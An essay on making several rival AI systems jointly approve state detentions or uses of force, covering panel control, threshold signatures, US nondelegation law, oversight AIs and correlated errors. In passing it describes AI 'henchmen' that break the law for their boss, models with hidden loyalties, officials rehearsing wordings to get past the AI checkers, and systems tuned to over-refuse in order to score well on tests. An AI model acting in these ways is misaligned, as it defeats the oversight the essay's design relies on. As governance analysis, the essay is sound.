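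Facebook's Oversight Board was meant to watch a company that still stood above it. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) says the company set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company in this position decides both what its overseer can review and how long it lasts. With AI, the public may not even know which models have been selected for oversight. By her account, an American executive order of June 2026 lets the National Security Agency use a classified process to designate "covered frontier models", which the government can then examine early.

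An official who chose the developers would have influence over every case without corrupting anyone. He could send a dozen systems the same two hundred invented detention files and appoint the three that approved most often. If one of them later refused too often, he could drop it when its contract came up for renewal.

The wording of the question matters almost as much. The systems would have to judge the case themselves if asked "Will she probably cause violence, and would a milder measure prevent it?", but would mainly be deferring if asked "Could a reasonable minister think this order necessary?" An official who controlled the wording could also keep rephrasing a weak request. If each version had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting past all three systems, twenty versions would give him a 64 per cent chance of at least one approval. With private copies of the systems, he could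 test versions until one worked and submit only that one, which no minister has ever been able to do with a judge.

Controlling which facts the systems see may be the hardest abuse to detect, because every system can still work as its developer intended. The police report might quote the organiser's message that the movement should "shut the city down" and omit the next one, which calls for a bus strike. Everything in the file would be genuine. A police chief could mislead a scrupulous minister in the same way.

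An official with sole power to approve updates could accept those that allowed more detentions and reject those that allowed fewer, citing reliability each time. Developers could do the same if they kept this power. Stanger notes that a leading AI company typically trains its model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and unilaterally revises the rules for using it.

Whoever counts the systems' answers has to interpret them, because they include reasons as well as verdicts. One system might approve a detention "provided that a court reviews it within two days", and the person counting would decide whether that is an approval. That person could also record a late answer as consent, or write "approved" where a system had refused.

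The officers who carry out the panel's decision can ignore it, or exceed it by holding the organiser for sixty days instead of thirty. Hobbes thought that people who looked to the law alone for protection forgot that laws are "of no power to protect them without a sword" in someone's hands.

Whoever can declare an emergency exception has the widest power, because the exception suspends the panel in every case at once. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception. Pettit (2019), in *The Elusive Sovereign*, replies that a state with divided powers may recognise no such person, and that someone who suspends the law without recognised authority is only capable of a coup, not sovereign. He is right about legal authority, but the organiser is jailed in either case. The difference may still matter to her, since police who realise they are joining a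 coup have a reason to hesitate. A statute that let the minister suspend the panel whenever he thought the matter urgent would remove that reason.

Giving these eight powers to eight different officials would not solve the problem. Dividing power protects people when an act requires all the parts, as when one officer must request a detention and another must approve it. Here one part may be nearly enough by itself. If the minister chooses the developers, the police chief supplies the facts and a technician counts the answers, the organiser has three people to fear instead of one. The police chief would still need a minister to make the request, but he could deceive the minister too. Each power therefore needs a second holder who can object to how the first uses it. Somebody has to appoint that second holder, so Hobbes's regress starts again on a smaller scale. It stops only if the holders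 come from bodies that can already check one another.

### What the remedies leave open

Different branches could fill the seats, with the legislature choosing one developer, the highest court another and the government the third. The minister could then no longer pick three compliant systems. But the same party can control both the legislature and the government. *Harnessing Distrust and the Power of Intercession for the Separation of Powers* (Allard-Tremblay, 2022) discusses Jacob Levy's argument that parties have linked the legislature to the executive and so weakened the legislature's motive to restrain it. A prime minister with a loyal majority would in effect fill two of the three seats. The court's chosen system could still block the order if approval had to be unanimous, but not if two approvals were enough.

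A body outside the three branches could fill a seat instead. *Guarantor institutions* argues that the traditional branches, alone or together, cannot credibly guarantee every constitutional norm, so states need separate bodies such as electoral commissions and anti-corruption watchdogs. But in *A republican dispersion of powers* (2020), Pettit observes that the legislature or the administration generally appoints these bodies, and that they are independent only to the extent that their appointer cannot resist their judgments. The appointment rule makes some difference. Pettit thinks that requiring only a simple Senate majority to confirm American judges encourages presidents to choose them by party. A two-thirds rule for panel seats would give the opposition a say and let it keep a seat empty. American law also limits how far Congress can hand public power to private companies, whoever selects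 them.

A second source of evidence would help against a selective file. The organiser's lawyer could submit her own account, and the telephone company could send the panel a complete log of the messages. This works least well for evidence governments tend to rely on in emergencies, such as a secret informant's word, because only one agency has it. Two agencies may also unknowingly be repeating the same informant. If the decision is due within hours, the side that prepared its file in advance has an advantage that no rule about sources removes.

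Cryptography can do more about the counting, because a calculation can replace the clerk. Suppose a secret code releases a detention order to the police, and any two of the three systems should be able to produce it. Adi Shamir published a way to split such a code in 1979. His method treats the code as a number, say 7, and uses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each system gets a different point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point isn't enough, because lines from every height on the axis pass through it. If all three systems must agree, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine. Practical versions use very large numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that one point doesn't reveal even the code's rough size.

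Anyone who sees the assembled code can use it again, so a better design has each system use its share of a signing key to contribute part of a digital signature on the exact text of one order. The signature is valid only if enough systems contribute, and changing thirty days to sixty in the order makes it invalid. A clerk can no longer turn a refusal into an approval. But each system is a program on somebody's computer, and an administrator who manages all three computers can collect the shares. Whoever created the shares may also have kept copies. Under a unanimity rule, losing one share would block every later order, so officials will want a recovery key. Whoever holds that key is the apex, because they can release orders without any system's approval.

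Requiring a fixed version of each AI system guards against secret changes. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the system, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of it, and the police accept answers only from a system with that fingerprint. The fingerprint has to cover the standing instructions and surrounding software as well as the trained model. Special hardware can then show outsiders which version is running. Stanger wants AI operators to prove what their machines run without being able to read what users do on them, and says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute already demonstrates this for consumers.

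Freezing a system also freezes its faults, including any secret loyalty, and leaves it ignorant of later changes in the law. Freezing makes rehearsal easier too, since a wording that gets past the system today will probably still work next month. Someone also has to examine the first version, and someone eventually has to approve its replacement. Ajeya Cotra runs into this difficulty on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she is interested in requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. She would also have them train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make secret retraining difficult. She acknowledges that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Universities are a possible third party, but Stanger, who once thought them the right body to govern AI systems, now doubts that they can write rules for companies they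 depend on for computing power and research credits.

Locks on equipment can stop officials who ignore the panel's refusal. A telephone exchange could reject any wiretap that lacked the panel's signature, and an armed drone could stay on the ground without it. Detention is harder to prevent this way, because officers can detain someone without using locked equipment. If the prison's admission software rejected the organiser's file, they could hold her somewhere else. Locks would work better as machines replaced officers, which is when the state would need them most. But they would give more power to whoever maintained them or held the manual override. A lock also doesn't necessarily divide power, since the coded locks on American nuclear weapons help to reserve the decision to use them for the president alone.

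None of these devices settles who may declare an exception. The statute could require the minister to get a court's agreement and end the exception after a few days unless the legislature renewed it. That would protect the organiser from a minister acting alone, but not from one whose party controlled the legislature and had chosen the judges.

### A separation of powers in software

*AgentCity*, published in April 2026, combines several of these remedies. Its AI agents write their rules as smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. Other software can act only within those contracts, so they serve as a lock on the equipment. If monitoring detects something suspicious and the humans in charge do nothing, the platform halts the activity automatically. Its designers, Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang, write that this makes unconstitutional rules impossible as well as punishable.

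However, people wrote the constitution that makes the rules impossible to break. The platform's founders install foundational contracts at the start, which only humans can amend. Humans also set what Ruan and Zhang call constitutional parameters, including the minimum participation for a valid vote, the stake that an agent must put up, and the threshold for an automatic halt. The agents control what work gets done but not the rules by which the platform evaluates them. In the detention case, humans with the equivalent powers would decide how many approvals are enough and when a safeguard takes effect. The automatic halt protects against humans who fail to act, but humans could disable it by raising the threshold until nothing triggered it.

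Four "clerk" agents that the platform supplies also have some control. The Registrar records the agents' identities and links each to a responsible human. The Speaker coordinates deliberation, the Regulator inspects the process and prepares briefings on the evidence, and the Codifier turns what the agents have agreed into working code. None of the clerks can vote, but a Regulator could still change a decision by leaving out half the evidence, much as the police chief could, and a Codifier could change one by mistranslating the result. Contracts restrict what the clerks may do, and the public record lets humans review it. Ruan and Zhang leave for future work whether to make the clerks' roles elective and how a hostile clerk might exploit them.

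Ruan and Zhang want humans in control at the base, with every agent answering to a human owner, and they assume that most owners are reasonable. A state that adopted a concurrence rule would have to decide which humans held the corresponding power to rewrite its statute. If an ordinary legislative majority held it, a government with a loyal majority could repeal the rule within days. Pettit would give the people control over the framework of government, through referendums that citizens can start and that are protected against lobbies. Voters would then stand above the panel, and Hobbes would be right that somebody has the last word. But their last word would concern the rules, and using a referendum to jail one organiser would be slow and public.

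## The case for keeping the veto with elected bodies and courts

When a minister asks to detain an organiser, three companies have a say because each company's AI system can refuse. Voters can rewrite the statute, but they have no say in that decision. Some writers agree that an automated government needs new checks but would leave the power to refuse with legislators and judges, who would use AI to help them exercise it.

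### Nobody elected the developers

The democratic objection applies even if all three developers are scrupulous. Each must decide, when training its system, how much evidence of planned violence justifies thirty days in a cell, and under a unanimity rule the strictest standard becomes national policy. Citizens who find it too strict can't vote the company out and can only ask their representatives to change the unanimity rule. Under Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, this arrangement seems as objectionable as an unchecked minister, who at least has to face an election.

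*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about AI systems that act on their developers' values. Its example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse because Google had tuned it to vary the people in its pictures. Many critics concluded that Google's employees were imposing their politics on everyone. The paper argues that when an AI system has to refuse its user, the reason should come from the law, which in a republic has more legitimacy than any other source of values. In the United States, a bill has to pass two houses with different electorates, and courts can strike down the resulting law. There is also a settled procedure for disputes about what a law means, but none for disputes about a company's idea of good behaviour.

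Defenders of a concurrence rule can answer that a power to block is much less dangerous than a power to command, since the panel can't jail anyone. Democracies already let some unelected people block the state. A single juror can prevent a conviction in an American criminal trial, and few people consider that power tyrannical. But a juror hears only one case, whereas a developer's system would sit on every case, and the company might keep the power to change it.

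The case for an AI veto is weaker where the state's inaction also hurts people. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, and then a mob, kept nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock until President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them in. Sending the soldiers was a domestic use of force, and anyone able to veto it could have left the students to the mob. Private groups can use violence to dominate people as thoroughly as a government can, so whoever can veto those people's protection has power over them.

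A veto holder who can bargain can also use the veto to win concessions. In 1628, when Charles I needed Parliament's consent to new taxes, Parliament withheld the money until he accepted the Petition of Right, which condemned imprisonment without stated cause. Few people now regret that, but a developer could use the same method to get a larger contract by offering the ministry a more lenient system. Freezing each system's version would limit such deals, since the developer couldn't change the system's answers until the next update.

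The difference between blocking and commanding therefore supports only a narrow rule. It is most convincing for detention without charge, because the police keep their ordinary powers of arrest after a refusal, and least convincing for force that protects people from an armed group. An exception for force that carries out a court's judgment would have covered Little Rock, where soldiers enforced federal court orders, but it would also return the decision about using force to judges.

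### What American law requires

The private nondelegation doctrine is American courts' version of this objection. It bars the federal government from giving unsupervised public power to a private party. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had required smaller coal producers to follow the minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers agreed on with mine workers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private businesses whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

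*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) made that test easier to meet. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private non-profit company to administer a fund that helps make telecommunications affordable. The company projects the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenues, and the commission sets what the carriers must pay. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future* reports that the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The Court found it enough that the company's recommendations had no effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given".

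Lower courts have since disagreed about whether private bodies may enforce rules themselves. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. At first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) couldn't question its policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional, and Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. In June, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the same court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking but not with enforcement, because the corporation could still issue subpoenas, conduct searches and levy fines without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit had upheld those powers in 2025, partly because the FTC can review penalties and could write a rule requiring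 its permission in advance.

Petitions from both cases were pending before the Supreme Court in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal government defends the law in Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), which describes the corporation's role as to "assist" the FTC. This is the kind of role the older cases allow.

The panel's approval of a detention would raise little difficulty under this doctrine, because the detention would still need the minister's signature. Its refusals are harder to defend, since they take effect at once and no public body can reverse them. However, a refusal alone may not count as public power. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the agriculture secretary regulate a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Court treated their consent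 as a condition that Congress had placed on its own regulation. The ruling supports the panel, but the growers were voting on rules for their own trade, while the developers would be deciding about someone else's liberty.

In 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a law that required Amtrak, the passenger railway, and a federal agency to develop performance standards jointly, partly because the agency couldn't adopt its own version without Amtrak's consent. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government, so it didn't decide whether a private company could hold such a veto.

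If the courts insisted on a public body that can reverse refusals, the choice of body would determine whether an apex returned. An executive agency would be the worst choice. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against laws that protect the heads of "independent" executive agencies from dismissal. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, asks whether the agencies themselves are still lawful, given that Congress meant them to be independent. An agency head whom the president can dismiss is unlikely to uphold a refusal the president dislikes, so in practice the panel would only advise.

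Turning the panel into a public corporation would avoid the rule about private power but raise a problem under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which normally has the president appoint officers who hold significant federal authority, with the Senate's consent. The Fifth Circuit held that the clause doesn't cover the racing corporation's directors, because the corporation is private. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. On that view, a developer's directors might need presidential appointment before their system could block a detention.

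A court would be a better supervisor. A refusal could stand unless a judge, on the minister's application, overruled it in a published decision. The judge wouldn't have ultimate control, because she couldn't start a detention herself and a higher court could correct her. The leading cases all put an agency in this role, so it is uncertain whether a court would satisfy them.

### Systems that refuse by themselves

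O'Keefe and colleagues would put the check inside the AI systems that do the government's work. They use the term "AI henchman" for a system that breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit its boss. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that staff withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If the warden were an AI system, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the staff were deceived and some states are immune from such claims.

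Under this approach, lawmakers decide which laws an AI system must obey, especially the core of constitutional and criminal law. Before an agency may use a system in a sensitive role, evaluators test how reliably it follows those laws, and it must reach a minimum score. The system refuses any order that it determines would break one of them. It might determine this by predicting how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Courts could cancel directives from systems that don't meet the standard, and manufacturers could build chips that run only certified systems.

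In the detention case, the ministry's own system would refuse to prepare the order if the emergency statute didn't cover it. No company would hold a formal veto, and the check would also apply to orders that the minister kept from a panel. But the organiser would depend on one judgment instead of three. A state could combine the two checks by making every member of the panel a law-following AI.

Someone must also decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and they leave open whether its AI systems could lawfully refuse to follow one. If the systems couldn't refuse, the president could interpret the emergency statute to cover the organiser. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single district judge's ruling might change how every law-following system behaves.

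A law-following system has no ground for refusing an order that is lawful but abusive. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One officer who reads an activist's public posts does little damage, but a system that reads everybody's posts and reports only the opposition's offences might do a great deal without clearly breaking any law.

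### Consent before deployment

To address those gaps, O'Keefe proposed during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the executive branch be required to get Congress's approval for a particular AI system before using it. Congress would first list the functions most open to abuse, which might include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and military deployment at home. It would ban AI from these functions by default, with exceptions for narrow systems that pose little risk and for building and testing prototypes.

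To deploy any other system, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal explaining how it works, how it performed in tests, what safeguards it has and who may use it. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting that one deployment. The bill could set an expiry date, require regular reports or cancel the permission if the executive broke a condition. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

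Ordinary legislation avoids a constitutional problem. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress couldn't overturn the executive's decision to let an individual stay in the country. Congress had to pass a bill through both houses and present it to the president. Under the same ruling, a congressional committee probably couldn't veto the organiser's detention.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, legislators would decide before riots break out which AI system may sift intercepted messages or recommend people for detention. Their approval would give the system a democratic mandate that a panel of commercial products lacks. It also helps that they would decide before knowing whom the ministry will use it against. But they would have no vote when the ministry later seeks to act against a particular organiser. A minister who used only human officers wouldn't need their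 consent at all, whereas a concurrence rule would apply however he prepared the order.

Congress would also find it harder to withdraw permission than to give it. Unless the permission expired, Congress would have to pass another bill to repeal it, and if the president vetoed the bill, two thirds of each house would have to vote to override.

O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that the requirement could weaken the state. Because he would ban systems by default, a deadlocked Congress would block useful ones along with dangerous ones. Some people object to a developer's veto because inaction can hurt people. The same objection applies here, though voters can remove the legislators responsible.

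### A legislature whose AI reads every order

Fisher wants Congress to keep monitoring AI systems after they go into use. In his 2030 scenario, a president tells the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents. It refuses because using the FBI for political aims is illegal. The president then claims to have reason to believe that his rival in the last election is a terrorist working with an enemy, and the AI starts to investigate.

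A second AI, controlled by Congress, reviews every order the president gives. It is sealed to protect state secrets, so legislators see only the orders it flags. It flags this order as unusual but legal and sends it to a small Senate subcommittee. The senators approve ten billion tokens (the units of text that AI systems process), worth about $10,000, for their AI to follow the investigation. It finds signs that a foreign AI has planted the evidence, and the president has to try something else. To keep the two branches evenly matched, Fisher would guarantee Congress as much computing power as the executive has.

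This scheme suits the organiser's case well because she belongs to the opposition and the file against her may look lawful. A law-following AI might approve the order, while Congress's AI could flag it as suspicious. Like law-following AI, the scheme would also cover orders that never reach a panel, provided the minister gave them to an AI system.

However, a flag doesn't suspend the order. In the story, the FBI's AI keeps investigating while the senators watch, and in the detention case the organiser would already be in a cell. Fisher would let Congress quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. That is a drastic way to free one person, since it could also stop AI systems doing work that everyone needs, and after *Chadha* a subcommittee probably couldn't do it alone. A concurrence rule would stop the one order without interrupting other work.

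### Whether public systems have separate wills

Public control of the checking systems helps the organiser only if the public bodies sometimes oppose one another. Party loyalty can prevent that, as the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes have argued. In Fisher's scheme, the senators decide whether to pay for further inquiry. If the president's party controlled the subcommittee, they could refuse to pay for one even after Congress's AI had correctly flagged the organiser's detention.

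O'Keefe's proposal deals with this better because it divides expertise by party. He wants a congressional office for AI with separate majority and minority staffs. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have significant protection. The opposition would then have its own experts to examine a proposed system, though not necessarily the votes to stop it. The Senate's filibuster currently lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills, but without it a united majority could approve a system over the minority's objections.

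Congress and the courts would probably buy AI systems from the same few developers as the executive, so a fault in one widely used model could mislead all three branches, even if each branch owned its system. Public control does change who writes a system's instructions, approves its updates and sees its answers. But after a landslide, members of one party may control these things for both the executive and Congress, leaving only the courts, where judges appointed by earlier governments still sit, as a separate check.

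Fisher's story contains one check that doesn't depend on the majority. Congress is too short of computing power to examine the president's rigged system properly, so a million citizens pool the computing power the law guarantees them and find the system's hidden disposition. They can do this only because the system's training data is public, and they can't block the system themselves.

The opposition has the clearest motive to resist the organiser's detention, since its own members could be next. A statute could let the opposition choose and instruct one of the checking systems, whose refusal would stand until a judge overruled it. That system would be independent of the minister even when his party held every other office. But the opposition would be tempted to refuse anything that might make the government look competent, and judges would then decide most of the cases.

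## How a rule of agreement changes mistakes

The statute has to set the number of approvals an order needs, whoever holds the veto. Requiring more approvals reduces the chance that an abusive order passes but increases the chance that a proper one is blocked. The size of both effects depends on whether the systems make mistakes on the same cases.

### Three systems that err separately

Suppose each of the three systems wrongly approves 10 per cent of abusive detention orders and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of proper ones. Suppose their errors are also independent, so that one system's mistake on an order doesn't change the chance that the others will make a mistake on it.

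If all three systems must approve, an abusive order goes through only when all three are wrong. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the chance with one system. But the panel also blocks more proper orders, because a single mistaken refusal is enough to stop one. All three approve a proper order 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of the time, so the panel blocks about 14 per cent of proper orders, nearly three times as many as one system would.

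If two approvals are enough, an abusive order succeeds when exactly two systems are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are. The combined probability is 2.8 per cent. By the same calculation, 0.7 per cent of proper orders are blocked. A majority rule therefore makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single system, while unanimity protects much better against abuse but blocks more proper orders.

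A ministry that can take its request to any of three suppliers needs only one approval. In that case, 27 per cent of abusive orders get approval from at least one system.

### One cause that fools all three

Now suppose the systems have a common cause of error, such as a legal commentary that all three developers used in training, and it leads all three systems to approve the same 5 per cent of abusive orders. Each system still errs on 10 per cent of abusive orders overall, so its error rate on the other 95 per cent is about 5.3 per cent.

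Unanimity now lets through 5 per cent of abusive orders, plus about 0.01 per cent on which all three systems happen to err independently. That is fifty times as many as before, although no system has become less accurate. Under the majority rule, the share rises proportionally less, from 2.8 to 5.8 per cent. The table adds larger panels and keeps false refusals independent throughout.

| Approvals needed | Abusive orders let through, independent errors | Abusive orders let through, common cause | Proper orders blocked |
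|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| All four | 0.01% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 22.6% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 5.0% | 2.3% |

If the systems' errors share a common cause, requiring a fourth or fifth system to agree stops almost none of the remaining abuse and blocks more proper orders. Extra systems help more if the statute also relaxes unanimity. If errors are independent, requiring four approvals out of five leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than requiring three out of three. With the common cause, the four-out-of-five rule lets through the same 5 per cent of abusive orders but blocks far fewer proper ones. It is difficult, however, to find five developers whose systems are comparably able and separately trained.

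False refusals can share a cause too. If all three systems wrongly refused the same 2.5 per cent of proper orders, and each still refused 5 per cent overall, requiring unanimity would block about 10 per cent of proper orders instead of 14. Three identical systems would make exactly the same mistakes as one. Because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, they obstruct the government less but also give the organiser less protection.

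### Why measuring pairs can mislead

A unanimity rule lets an abusive order through only when every system is wrong about it. Predicting these failures requires only the joint failure rate, which is how often all the systems are wrong on the same case. A majority rule among three systems also fails when only two are wrong, so predicting its failures requires knowing how often smaller groups of systems are wrong together.

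The difference between unanimity and majority rule can be large. Suppose each pair of systems shares a blind spot that the third lacks, and each blind spot covers a different 5 per cent of abusive orders. Every system belongs to two pairs, so each errs on 10 per cent, as before. The three systems are never all wrong about the same order, so unanimity lets no abusive orders through. A majority rule lets through the orders in all three blind spots, or 15 per cent, which is worse than relying on any one system.

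Testing systems only two at a time can also mislead. Any two systems are wrong together on 5 per cent of abusive orders in the panel with pairwise blind spots, and on 5.3 per cent in the panel with the common cause. A tester who compared pairs would find the panels almost identical, although unanimity stops every abusive order in the first and lets one in twenty through in the second. To detect this difference, the tester has to run the whole panel on the same cases and count how often all its members fail together.

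Under unanimity, the rate of false refusals is the chance that at least one system wrongly refuses a proper order, so a single overcautious system can cause most false refusals. A developer that fears scandal could train its system to refuse nearly everything, and that system would rank first in tests that contain only abusive orders because it would refuse almost all of them.

### Matching the rule to the action

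Suppose a ministry submits 1,000 requests a year, of which 100 are abusive. With independent errors, requiring three approvals instead of two stops about 2.7 more abuses a year and blocks about 122 more proper requests, or about 45 for each abuse stopped. With the common cause, the third approval blocks about 163 proper requests for each abuse it stops. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether anyone can undo it.

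Unanimity suits domestic mass surveillance best. A new programme can usually wait a few weeks while officials answer objections. A wrongful programme may affect millions of people who never learn of it, and officials will still know what they have read after it ends.

The right rule for emergency detention is harder to choose. If the organiser is detained by mistake, she can't get back thirty days in a cell. But wrongly refusing to detain someone who is planning an attack may leave the victims exposed if the police lack grounds for an ordinary arrest. A statute could use both rules, requiring two approvals for detention of up to 48 hours and all three for anything longer. Some abusive orders would still keep people in custody for two days, but one system's mistaken refusal would not immediately release someone who was about to commit an attack.

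Different uses of force at home need opposite rules. If a minister wants soldiers to clear a peaceful square, delay does little harm, so requiring unanimity makes sense. If gunmen are holding a hospital, delay can kill, and even a majority rule may be too slow. But a minister who wants the square cleared will describe it as a hospital siege, so the faster rule needs to require evidence beyond officials' own description of the situation.

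Deadlines also raise the rate of false refusal. If each system has a 2 per cent chance of not answering in time, and silence counts as refusal, a unanimous panel blocks about 19 per cent of proper orders instead of 14. A two-out-of-three rule blocks only 1.4 per cent. Where minutes matter, a statute that lets the action start with fewer approvals and requires the full panel to approve its continuation would work better than one that relies on every system answering promptly.

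### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method's early advocates expected separately written programs to fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

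Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing them with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

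Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Shared training did not explain this, because programs from both universities contributed to the common faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot one of the two angles that would show they did. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and so lead people working separately to make the same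 mistakes. An ambiguous threat in a detention file could likewise lead AI systems from different developers to make the same mistake.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students blamed the casual way the student programmers had worked. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a development process close to the one Avizienis favoured, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

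Voting still greatly reduced failures. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed about once. The published counts imply that all three members of an average trio failed on the same input about once in a million, whereas independence predicts about once in six billion. Unanimous failure was rarer than majority failure, but assuming independence underestimated it by a far larger factor.

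These figures may make a panel that answers yes or no look more reliable than it would be. Each program in the experiment produced 241 results per input, so two programs that failed on the same input could still give different answers, and comparing them might reveal the failure. If two AI systems both wrongly approve a detention, their answers are necessarily the same, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

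In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools from several companies. They gave the tools the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against 115 expected. Majority voting cut average failures from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of all possible trios never failed. The worst trio still failed 419 times, since voting can't correct a mistake shared by most of the programs in a trio, and many of the 48 had drawn the wrong kind of circle around three points.

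Larger groups may add little. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44 per cent. Both experiments concern code and do not measure how often rival AI systems share errors of judgment.

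### Aircraft, railways and somewhere safe to stop

Some transport systems have used a form of unanimity for decades. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely by a backup procedure. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson cited both systems as reasons to find out whether separately written programs fail independently, because if both programs make the same error, the comparison doesn't detect it and the lights don't turn red.

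The railway used varied designs to decide when to stop a train, since a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its main flight controls have to keep working when its computers disagree. The Airbus A320 uses five flight computers of two kinds, with different hardware and software, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer*. The engineers wanted this variety so the aircraft would stay under control, because a design fault in one kind should leave the other working.

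*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how differently regulators treat the two situations. Airliner controls must be so reliable that nobody expects a catastrophic failure in the fleet's lifetime, which engineers usually take to mean a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure per hour. The computerised protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which acts only when something has gone wrong, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator accepted one in 1,000. A refused surveillance programme resembles the stopped train, while a refused request to defend a hospital is closer to a loss of control in flight.

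Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether variety in software is worth the expense. For the 777, Boeing relied mainly on one very good version of the software, supported by triplicated systems. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, lists triple computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. Even one version was hard to finish, and The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the final software arrived 11 months late. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several different versions were more reliable than one good one and cheaper in the long run, especially where failure is costly. Littlewood and colleagues were more cautious, accepting that diversity brings some improvement but finding no agreement on how much, and they considered the amount hard to establish for any particular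 system.

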